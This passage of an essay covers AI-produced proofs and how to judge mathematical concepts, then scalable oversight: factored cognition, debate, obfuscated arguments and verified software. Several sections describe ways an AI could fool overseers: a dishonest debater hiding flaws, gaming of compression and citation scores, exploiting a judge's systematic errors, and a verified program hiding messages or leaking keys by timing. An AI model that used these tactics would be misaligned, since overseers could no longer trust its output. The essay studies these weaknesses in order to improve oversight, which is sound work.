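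The philosopher and mathematician Jeremy Avigad defends a general version of this view. He holds that a formal derivation is enough to justify an informal claim, and that when mathematicians judge a proof correct, they are in effect judging that such a derivation exists. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) quote and oppose this view in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", meaning that it serves the purposes for which mathematicians want proofs. A correct proof may establish something trivial or unconnected to the rest of mathematics, and some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally fruitful.

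The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Avigad addresses what entitles someone to assert a theorem, while Weatherall and Wolfson address what makes a proof worth having. Avigad's standard is enough for an overseer who must accept or reject a result, but not for a mathematician deciding what to study next, because a valid derivation may contain nothing that helps with other problems.

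Weatherall and Wolfson also discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would ruin mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Unlike the oracle, an AI system with a proof assistant also produces a proof, which people can shorten, explain and take ideas from. But Rav worried about losing the search, and people may stop searching when a machine can answer first.

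### Asking authors to explain their work

Certificates make it possible to publish a correct theorem without understanding it, and some institutions have started to check the author's understanding separately. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Despite the limit, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences.

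A video is quick to watch and introduces reviewers to the paper, but it is an easy test to pass because an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. Live questions are harder to prepare for. In November, Lance Fortnow's blog post *How Will We Judge?* described advice to hiring committees from a group of faculty in the same field. They recommend that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

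The cut-off date implies that a list of publications no longer shows what its author knows. Limiting the number of publications also gives committees time to ask follow-up questions, such as what would go wrong if one hypothesis were missing. A candidate who understands the proof can usually answer that, but one who knows only that Lean accepted it may not be able to.

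## Choosing definitions and deciding what to prove

Someone who understands a theorem can usually say why it matters, but no proof assistant checks this. Infinitely many theorems follow from Lean's axioms, and Lean's rules don't distinguish the important ones. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, recalls that early researchers in automated reasoning used the name "British Museum algorithm" for listing every derivation in turn. This method produces almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

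The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, revives an older account of the choices that formal rules leave to people. In 1937 Edward Huntington described a system of logic with two basic operations, ab ("a and b") and a′ ("not a"). He defined a ∨ b as (a′b′)′, meaning "a or b", and proved that a(b ∨ c) equals ab ∨ ac. The postulates determine what a(b ∨ c) equals, but not whether anyone should ask, or why (a′b′)′ deserves its own symbol. Huntington attributed both choices to "human volition".

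The worth of a new concept is easily confused with the fidelity of a formal definition. A geometer can check a definition of Ricci curvature by comparing it with the existing concept, but a new concept has nothing to be compared with. Suppose someone calls a number "grey" if it is odd and its digits add up to a multiple of 7. Lean will accept this definition, along with a proof that there are infinitely many grey numbers (61, 601, 6001 and so on). The definition and the proof contain no mistakes, but there is no reason to study grey numbers.

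A definition can even be equivalent to a very useful one and still be nearly useless to people. William McCune used the theorem prover OTTER to show that a single equation defines a group, one of the central notions of algebra:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Venkatesh remarks that he could never use this definition in a course.

### The bridges of Königsberg

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives an example in which the new definition was the insight. Seven bridges connected the four parts of Königsberg, and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Trying routes didn't help, because each failure ruled out only that route.

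In 1736 Leonhard Euler counted the bridges at each part of Königsberg to determine whether a walk could cross all seven bridges exactly once. A walker who passes through a part uses two bridges, one to enter and one to leave. So on such a walk, every part must have an even number of bridges, except perhaps the ones where the walk starts and ends. The numbers were 5, 3, 3 and 3. All four are odd and at most two can be, so no such walk exists. Mathematicians now call the number of bridges at a part the degree of a vertex in a graph. Once someone has defined it, the proof takes a few lines that any checker could verify.

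Euler didn't think much of his solution to the Königsberg bridge problem. He wrote to the mayor of Danzig that it had little to do with mathematics, and that he didn't see why anyone should expect it from a mathematician. In 1750 he noticed that if a solid such as a cube has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. For the cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Later mathematicians found that for a suitable network drawn on a surface with g holes, V − E + F = 2 − 2g. Counting corners, edges and faces therefore reveals how many holes the surface has, and this became one of the starting points of topology. The word "graph" dates only from 1878, and the first textbook on graph theory appeared in 1936, two centuries after Euler's solution.

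Mathematicians with no interest in Königsberg adopted the concept of degree because it helped with their own problems, without any referee or committee ruling that it was a good one. Asvin G. argues that it matters more for a concept to open up new questions than to shorten old arguments. One such question, which lies behind the four-colour theorem, is how many colours a graph needs if neighbouring points must differ.

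Judging a definition by its use is slow and can go wrong. Heinrich Weber's 1908 algebra textbook relied on the functions f, f₁ and f₂. Later mathematicians preferred a single function, j, which is more elegant, but Weber's functions often have much simpler values. At √−11, for example, the value of f solves x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0, while the corresponding equation for j has a 15-digit coefficient.

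In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, used Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after his death, and only recognised that it was essentially valid once others had found different proofs. Venkatesh thinks this was partly because Weber was imprecise and Heegner was an outsider, and perhaps also because Weber's style had gone out of fashion. Mathematicians could have used a proof assistant to settle whether Heegner was right, but it would not have helped them see in 1930 that Weber's functions were worth keeping.

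### Who the concept is for

The value of a concept also depends on who uses it. Venkatesh compares his own solution of an olympiad problem with one by AlphaProof. The problem asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large. The only such pair is a = b = 1.

Venkatesh worked with remainders after division by a prime, as number theorists usually do. Most of school algebra, including division, still works with these remainders. He found that the primes that mattered were those dividing ab + 1. AlphaProof used remainders after division by ab + 1 itself, which in effect handled all those primes at once. Since ab + 1 is usually not prime, dividing one remainder by another can fail. Both arguments work, but only a person has much reason to prefer the one that feels like school algebra.

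Venkatesh expects machines to change which concepts people value. He once helped build an elaborate conceptual apparatus to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the apparatus, but says he and his co-author would not have built it if a machine could have found the answer.

### Does a good concept make mathematics shorter?

Some researchers would like to judge definitions and lemmas by a score that a computer can calculate immediately, instead of waiting for decades of use. Compression is an obvious candidate because good definitions and lemmas can shorten proofs enormously.

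Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, distinguish two lengths for each entry in mathlib. The wrapped length is the number of tokens in the entry as someone wrote it. The unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols left after replacing every name with whatever it stands for, all the way down. They propose two scores:

- Reductive compression is the unwrapped length divided by the wrapped length.
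- Deductive compression is the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement, both as written.

One study measured the lengths of about 460,000 entries, both as written (wrapped) and with every definition expanded (unwrapped). Each further layer of definitions roughly doubles the unwrapped length, which reaches about 10^104 for one result in algebraic geometry. The typical wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at every depth. This supports the study's claim that human mathematics lies where definitions save a lot of writing. However, the study did not test whether the highest-scoring entries are the ones mathematicians value.

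High reductive and deductive scores are easy to get. One entry in mathlib has 7 tokens but an unwrapped length of 10^48, because it is an abbreviation that refers to something deep. Its reductive compression is above 10^47, yet it adds almost nothing. An author can raise the deductive score by padding the proof. Barkeshli and colleagues propose an "efficiency" score that prevents padding from helping by using the shortest proof, but no general method can find the shortest proof.

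Even the length of a theorem's shortest proof can be a misleading guide to how interesting the theorem is. Pavel Pudlák studied the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. He showed that in a sufficiently rich, consistent system, any proof of this theorem has a length at least on the order of √k. A very large k can have a short description, so a very short statement can require an enormous proof. An AI system rewarded for deductive compression could produce one such theorem after another by changing k. Aksenov and colleagues, who raise this problem themselves, doubt that many people would find the individual theorems interesting.

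Compression may still help assess how well a proof is organised. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates that mathlib achieves 73% of the compression available in its proofs, and human research code 61%. OpenAI's proofs generally achieve a smaller share than mathlib's. However, the measure captures only repetition, so it would give Euler's definition no credit for making a new kind of argument possible. Comparing libraries this way also calls for caution, because *Lean Census* (2026) found that a variant of unwrapped length varies as much among areas of mathlib as among libraries.

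### Does a good concept get used?

Aksenov and colleagues also suggest scoring a concept by its place in the network of theorems, using an adaptation of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A hypothetical reader moves through mathlib at random, usually going from an entry to one that it cites but sometimes jumping elsewhere, preferably to an entry with high compression. An entry's score is the share of time the reader spends there. Without the jumps, the reader would end up at primitives such as "and", which are uninteresting even though everything depends on them. Aksenov and colleagues have not tested this score either.

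Gangloff tested simpler measures against choices people had already made, using three groups of mathlib theorems: 3,205 that the documentation lists as main results, those on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and 1,684 that have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. The figures below give the chance that a measure ranks a theorem from the group higher than another theorem in the same area. Guessing would give 50%.

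| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Use by later theorems | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Model combining features of the statement and proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model shown the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Combined model and language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

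For theorems, later use is the weakest of these measures, and adding it to the combined model makes almost no difference. A famous theorem may conclude a long line of work and have little built on it.

Mathlib's documentation lists 2,735 main definitions among about 43,000. Their use in later results identifies them 67.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for features available when a definition is written and 54.9% for the language model. Gangloff also found that a definition's form does not predict how much people will use it, which fits the history of Euler's degree, a definition that looks like simple counting. Still, 67.7% is modest, and an overseer would have to wait for the uses to accumulate.

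Measures of use would also be easy to manipulate if an AI system wrote both the definitions and the theorems. It could raise a definition's score by citing it everywhere, much as spammers build networks of web pages that link to each other. Careless work can make scores too low. In the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, citations of a duplicated lemma could be split among its copies.

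### Learning what mathematicians single out

Gangloff's combined model does better than any single measure because it learned from past choices how much weight to give each feature. It gives higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on a deep chain of results from several areas. The same pattern appears outside mathlib. A simpler version trained on mathlib scored 76.9% on the "100 theorems" list in the library of another proof assistant, Metamath, almost as high as one trained on Metamath itself (77.8%).

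The model can also predict some later choices. Gangloff trained versions of it on earlier versions of mathlib's curated lists, and these trained models ranked the theorems that curators later added at around the 88th percentile of those not yet listed. A language model did better, but this was a weak test of taste because the additions were mostly standard results whose importance it had already learned.

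A harder test is to tell good theorems from dull variants of them, such as special cases and slightly weaker versions. Gangloff had a language model write the variants, then tested whether the combined model could pick out the original. Without features that leaked hindsight, it ranked the original first in only 33% of cases, against 21% for guessing. This small advantage did not carry over to kinds of variant missing from its training. An AI system rewarded by such a model could therefore do well by submitting dull variants of theorems that people already admire. It could also look for needlessly roundabout proofs, since the model gives higher scores to long proofs that draw on several areas.

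The deeper problem is that the model learns from the choices a community has already made. If mathematicians in the 1930s had trained such a model on their recent papers, it would presumably have ranked Weber's functions low, as the mathematicians themselves did.

### Solving problems and posing them

AI systems are now extremely good at solving problems that people have posed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025.

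Such a list can't measure how well AI systems choose problems, because mathematicians had already chosen every problem on it. A new question has no mentions yet, so the count would be 32 whether AI systems had also posed a hundred excellent new questions or none.

The other well-known totals have the same limit. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems they were given. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems on the website ProofAtlas. Language models produce that ranking by comparing problems in pairs, and they take fame into account. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) describes the ranking as a model-based assessment, not an expert consensus.

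The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone's AI agent and counts a solution only if a proof checker accepts it. Within days of its launch in late November, it reported 2,616 solved. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that many of these problems come from an encyclopedia of integer sequences and that some of the proofs are for misstated problems.

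Programs were generating conjectures long before today's AI systems. One family, beginning with Graffiti in the 1980s, stores examples of graphs and looks for inequalities that hold for all the stored examples. Graffiti produced the conjecture that the average distance between two points of a connected graph is at most the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. Fan Chung proved this in 1988. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a recent version that also searches for new graphs that might refute its conjectures. But people still choose which objects and quantities such programs work with.

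Other programs invent statements in a formal language, try to prove them, and learn from the results. Barkeshli and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that two recent ones, Minimo and Fermat, had found theorems only in arithmetic and other elementary topics. They proposed an "acid test" in which a system must keep adding its discoveries to its knowledge base and making interesting new ones for as long as it runs. They knew of no system that had passed. In November, Gangloff still described the main AI achievements as work towards fixed goals within an existing framework.

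AI systems may still have new ideas. Asvin G., writing before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, thought they could not do what Euler did and create a concept while working on a problem. But he also thought that sufficiently hard problems regularly require new concepts, and if he is right about that, some of the proofs of 2026 probably contain them. A possible example is Claude's suggestion of using about √x theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to a 1946 conjecture in geometry. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Gangloff notes that the ideas behind the counterexample were already in the literature, though nobody had combined them in this way.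 It is too early to know whether any idea from these proofs will be as fruitful as Euler's.

Mathematicians disagree about whether anyone should be solving their problems at this rate. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) compares this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all his strange new identities. The comparison is funny but not quite fair, because Ramanujan, unlike OpenAI's agents, chose what to work on. The complaint is also odd, because mathematicians had published many of these problems in the hope that someone would solve them.

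Jordana Cepelewicz, maths editor at Quanta, argues that people pose problems largely because trying to solve them leads to new tools and questions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* goes further and treats good conjectures as a limited resource that mathematicians replenish by struggling with old ones. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers for fear that bots will collect them. The magazine gives no figures, so the practice may be rare. If it spreads, both people and AI systems will have fewer good questions to work on.

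## Whether the same separation can support oversight of AI outside mathematics

A proof assistant lets people accept a theorem without understanding the insight behind its proof. Much of the work people give to AI systems, such as designing a study or planning a business, has no kernel to check it. AI safety researchers have therefore looked for other forms of decomposed oversight, in which people or models judge small parts of the work separately.

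### Agents who live for one day

Decomposed oversight depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can split tasks into small, mostly independent subtasks. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) traces this hypothesis to Andreas Stuhlmüller.

The best-known model of this is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person gets a question and limited time to answer it, and may pass sub-questions to copies of themselves. Each copy may do the same, producing a tree of people who each see only a small part of the problem. Nobody could employ that many people, so Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, wanted to train AI models to imitate the tree. Beth Barnes explained the procedure on the podcast AXRP (2021). You first train a model to imitate you doing small tasks. You then answer harder questions with that model's help, and train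 a second model to imitate you and the first model working together. The second model stands in for a two-level tree, and each repetition adds another level.

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged this plan in a critique that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published. He imagined agents who know arithmetic and exist for only a day, long enough to learn algebra, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

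Hessian-free optimisation trains neural networks without writing out the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the network's error in each direction changes as you move in any direction. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table would have a trillion entries. The method needs only the table's effect on one direction at a time, which it can get by computing the slopes at two nearby points and subtracting.

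For example, the function x² + 3xy has slopes 2x + 3y and 3x. If x increases by 1, the slopes increase by 2 and 3, which form the first column of the Hessian. An agent who has learned only algebra can check these increases by subtracting the old slopes from the new ones, but is very unlikely to think of the method or see why anyone would want it.

The only way Yudkowsky could see for such agents to succeed was to run a huge computation that did their thinking for them and that they did not understand. Their good intentions would then not prevent harm, because when kind people each follow the rules for one part of a machine, none of them can tell whether the whole machine is working towards something harmful.

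Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He planned to start with weak agents that weren't pursuing anything harmful, then combine them without introducing harmful goals. He also accepted that the tree can't do better than one person thinking for as long as they like, but he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought the real disagreement was about whether thinking can be split up, and he proposed settling it by experiment.

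The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem by agents is perhaps the closest thing to such an experiment at scale, but the agents followed a known proof. A game called relay programming tests the harder case, in which nobody has the idea yet. Each player works on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passes their notes to the next player. One puzzle is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes, including itself. The digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, form three: 41,063,625, 56,623,104 and 66,430,125.

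Labeling each cube with its digits in ascending order helps, because cubes are rearrangements of each other exactly when their labels match. All three cubes above get the label 01234566. Once one player has written this idea down, the next can probably finish the program. Until then, each new player may spend most of their ten minutes reading notes about approaches that failed.

### The Ramanujan objection

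Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has cited the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case for factored cognition, because Ramanujan's answers seemed to come to him instantly. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells the best-known example. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The problem is to find n and x.

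Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the problem for streets of every length. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

Checking his answer is easy. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. For n = 288 and x = 204, both sides of this equation are 41,616.

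Some algebra also shows where the continued fraction comes from. The condition is the same as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1, so (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 produces such approximations, and every second one gives a solution: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204.

According to the post, people can verify Ramanujan's results step by step, as later mathematicians have done for nearly all of them, but step-by-step reasoning might not have been able to produce them. That matters because Christiano wanted the tree to have all the knowledge the AI system has, so that the system could not act on something its overseers had missed. An overseer who only has to accept or reject a house number doesn't need all that knowledge. But if an AI system recommends a merger because of an intuition it can't explain, no short calculation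 can confirm the advice.

A reply to the post suggests that the tree could work out how the system reasons and then reason the same way, but notes that this might take far more resources than running the system. The tree could instead reject anything it can't understand within a fixed budget, which would be safer but would discard many good ideas.

Splitting a task into smaller ones also has to stop somewhere. You know that 5 × 8 is 40 without seeing how your brain produced the answer, and a chess master judges a position in much the same way. Such a judgement can't be divided among other people, because even the expert doesn't know what steps it consists of. Sometimes the expert can justify the answer afterwards in smaller steps, as anyone can with 5 × 8. When that isn't possible, the tree of subtasks has to include people who already have the skill, because others can't gain ten years of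 experience in a day.

### What formal proof has that other work lacks

Some people who doubt that factored cognition works in general are much more optimistic about it in mathematics. They also accept that markets and production lines split work successfully. But overseeing AI this way would require splitting every problem that comes up, then every sub-problem, and a single one that can't be split could spoil the result.

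Their optimism about mathematics makes sense, because formal proof meets four conditions that are rare elsewhere:

1. Someone fixes the claim in advance, including every definition it uses.
2. The author writes down every step.
3. The checker can judge each step without knowing what the argument is for.
4. One bad step sinks the proof, and the checker looks at every step.

HCH has trouble with all four. The question at the top may be vague, and much of the reasoning stays in people's heads. Whether a sub-answer is good enough can depend on how someone higher up wants to use it. A wrong answer can also spread because it is persuasive. In a very large tree, someone near the bottom will occasionally send up an alarming and convincing message instead of an answer. The messages most likely to reach the top are the ones people feel they must pass on, true or not.

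### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to make the judge's task much smaller. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function's steps, the critic disputes one call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

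In debate, the judge follows a single path through the argument instead of checking every step, and relies on the debaters to choose that path well. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, this is because the complete argument, in a form that people can judge, may be too long even for the AI system to write out, although the system's own reasoning is short.

This works only if the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument.

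Édouard Lucas knew that 2^67 − 1 was not prime but couldn't factor it, so he would probably have lost such a debate. If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 12.1 billion. Suppose an opponent claims that 2^67 − 1 is prime and offers two sub-claims: it has no prime factor up to 6 billion, and none between 6 billion and its square root. Lucas knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. Whichever he challenges, the opponent splits its range in half again. If Lucas guesses every time, he has roughly a 1 in 12 billion chance of ending at the factor, 193,707,721, so in nearly every debate the judge would see him challenge a true claim.

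Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a much larger number chosen to be hard to factor. They didn't expect this example to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by their experiments with human debaters, who argued about physics problems such as a ball on a string. A simple strategy for the dishonest debater is to choose a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and supports their answer, then defend the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

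The honest arguments looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out two of them, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim.

A kernel doesn't have this problem because it checks every line. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had contained one bad line among its 17 million, a judge who sampled 1,000 lines at random would have had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of finding it.

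### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that they are right unless they contain many flaws. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors designed a protocol called prover–estimator debate for the second kind. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

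This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and all of them must be correct. Bob can't find a flaw, so he gives each step a 99.9% probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is about 37%. To win, Alice has to show that Bob is wrong about a particular step, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

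An honest Alice with a correct argument of 1,000 steps has nearly the same problem, because the difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small to establish in a debate. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. It rejects other arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety.

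Their paper also illustrates why checking proofs by machine is useful. The main theorem in an early version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and calculates the resources it requires. In the paper's example, an AI system claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says two thirds of the papers support it, when no more than half do. Then she is lying about at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she listed as supportive, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4.

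If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses.

Alice may have to defend each paper with further evidence, and that evidence with more, for several levels. If Bob's chance is 1/4 at each of five levels, he catches her at least once in 1,024 attempts on average, so 5,000 repetitions would expose her with more than 99% probability. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, reading the whole argument would mean checking about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but not inspect how people reach them.

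These protocols reject arguments of the kind found in mathematical proofs, where one false step can undermine the conclusion. If a conclusion depends on all 99 of its sub-claims and one is false, Bob has a 1 in 99 chance of picking the false one at random, and a long proof is far more fragile than that. Mathematicians can rely on such arguments because a kernel almost never misjudges a step, but people who judge by impression need arguments whose conclusions still hold when some of the support fails.

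That support also has to be independent. If three sources are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three took their numbers from the same faulty dataset, the majority is no better than one source. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that the standard way of making an argument stable assumes the evidence is independent, but the protocol cannot verify that. The designers of prover–estimator debate list this as an open problem.

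### What happened when people tried it

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only one step. The arguments supported true or false claims about film reviews, and participants saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. Combined judgements of individual steps were more accurate, and participants caught a bad step more often when arguments had two levels of support rather than one. But participants disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the answers.

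Splitting a task into separate calls to an AI model can use many more tokens (short pieces of text) without improving accuracy. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compares several methods on school-level math word problems. A model that answered immediately was right 33% of the time. When it wrote out its reasoning in one pass, it was right 93.2% of the time and used about 400 tokens. When it planned subtasks and carried them out in separate calls, it was right 92.3% of the time and used about 2,440 tokens. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, and separating them added no further gain. Each separate call also received the original question and the earlier results, so the comparison did not test whether a model can carry out a step without that context.

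Debate has had more success with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side.

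| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after talking to one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human judges did improve, but a judge who is right 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, can't certify a result as a kernel can. Such a judge might still help to train an AI system, because random errors partly cancel out over many debates, but systematic errors don't, and the system could learn to exploit them. Most of the AI judges improved little or not at all, and in groups of similar AI judges, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones.

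*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it found that a weaker AI judge gained more from extra rounds of debate. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. It then judged more reliably when it saw an answer, a criticism and a reply than when it saw only the answer and the criticism. A normal judge gained nothing from the reply. But the models in this experiment were learning from the debates, whereas Carro and colleagues used models without further training. Debate may therefore work better after training, at least on problems with answers that researchers can check.

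### Verified software

Formal proof extends most easily to software, because a program is already a formal text. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, describes start-ups that are building AI systems that use Lean to prove programs free of bugs. Experts can do this by hand, but it takes years. They first need a specification, a formal statement of how the program should behave, which plays the same role as the statement of a theorem.

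de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that specifications are often much easier to write than fast programs. A slow program that is obviously correct can even serve as the specification. An AI system then writes a fast version and proves that both always give the same result, and nobody has to understand the tricks that make it fast. This is the separation of insight from local verification again.

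De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance and ran the library's existing tests on the result. Claude then proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original data. The limit was only a convenience for the proof, and a presentation that Lean (2026) published in June gives a version in which the user chooses the maximum size.

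*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the lean-zip library. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code wouldn't know it had been verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code on 105 million inputs. It found no memory faults in the verified code, an excellent result for this type of software, but found two bugs elsewhere.

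The first was in the lean-zip code that opens archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

The second bug was in the software that runs every Lean program. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24 bytes, but the computer's counter starts again from 0 after 2^64 − 1. If n was 2^64 − 1, the program reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more than that into them. A proof about lean-zip couldn't rule this out, because it assumed that the underlying software worked.

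Even without these bugs, the theorem says less than it seems to. The following "compression library" satisfies the same kind of guarantee:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

example (data : ByteArray) : decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
```

A toy compression library that returns all data unchanged would always give back the original after decompressing, but it would never make anything smaller. The main theorem about lean-zip covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, so it doesn't apply to a file that an attacker has made. The real library does much more than the toy, and Claude proved other properties of it, but a user can't learn this from the main theorem alone.

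In *breaking provably correct leftpad*, Plant had similar doubts about some much smaller programs, which add characters to the start of a text until it reaches a given length. Plant worked out the right answers for a few ordinary inputs by hand, ran the programs on those inputs, and showed that "provably correct" programs can still surprise their users.

### X and only X

De Moura's claim that "A proof cannot be gamed" is right about the stated theorem, barring soundness bugs, but a program can satisfy the theorem and also do something else. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. In his example, X is "this program solves a Rubik's Cube". You can confirm that by running the program, but it might also access the computer's memory in a pattern that makes the hardware send out mobile-phone signals.

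Proving that the program solves every scrambled cube wouldn't rule out signals, because the theorem doesn't cover them. You would have to prove further theorems to exclude other behaviour, and some of these are quite practical to prove. An ordinary Lean function that returns a list of moves can't open a file or contact a server, because Lean gives a different type to programs that do. The function could still hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions. You could prevent that by requiring the shortest solution and, if there are several, the first alphabetically.

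Each of these theorems rules out a danger that someone has thought of. De Moura gives the realistic example of an AI system that rewrites encryption software. The new code always gives the right output, but its running time depends slightly on the secret key, so an attacker who times it could learn the key. A proof can rule this out only if the specification covers running time. To rule out Yudkowsky's phone signals, the specification would also have to describe the computer's hardware.

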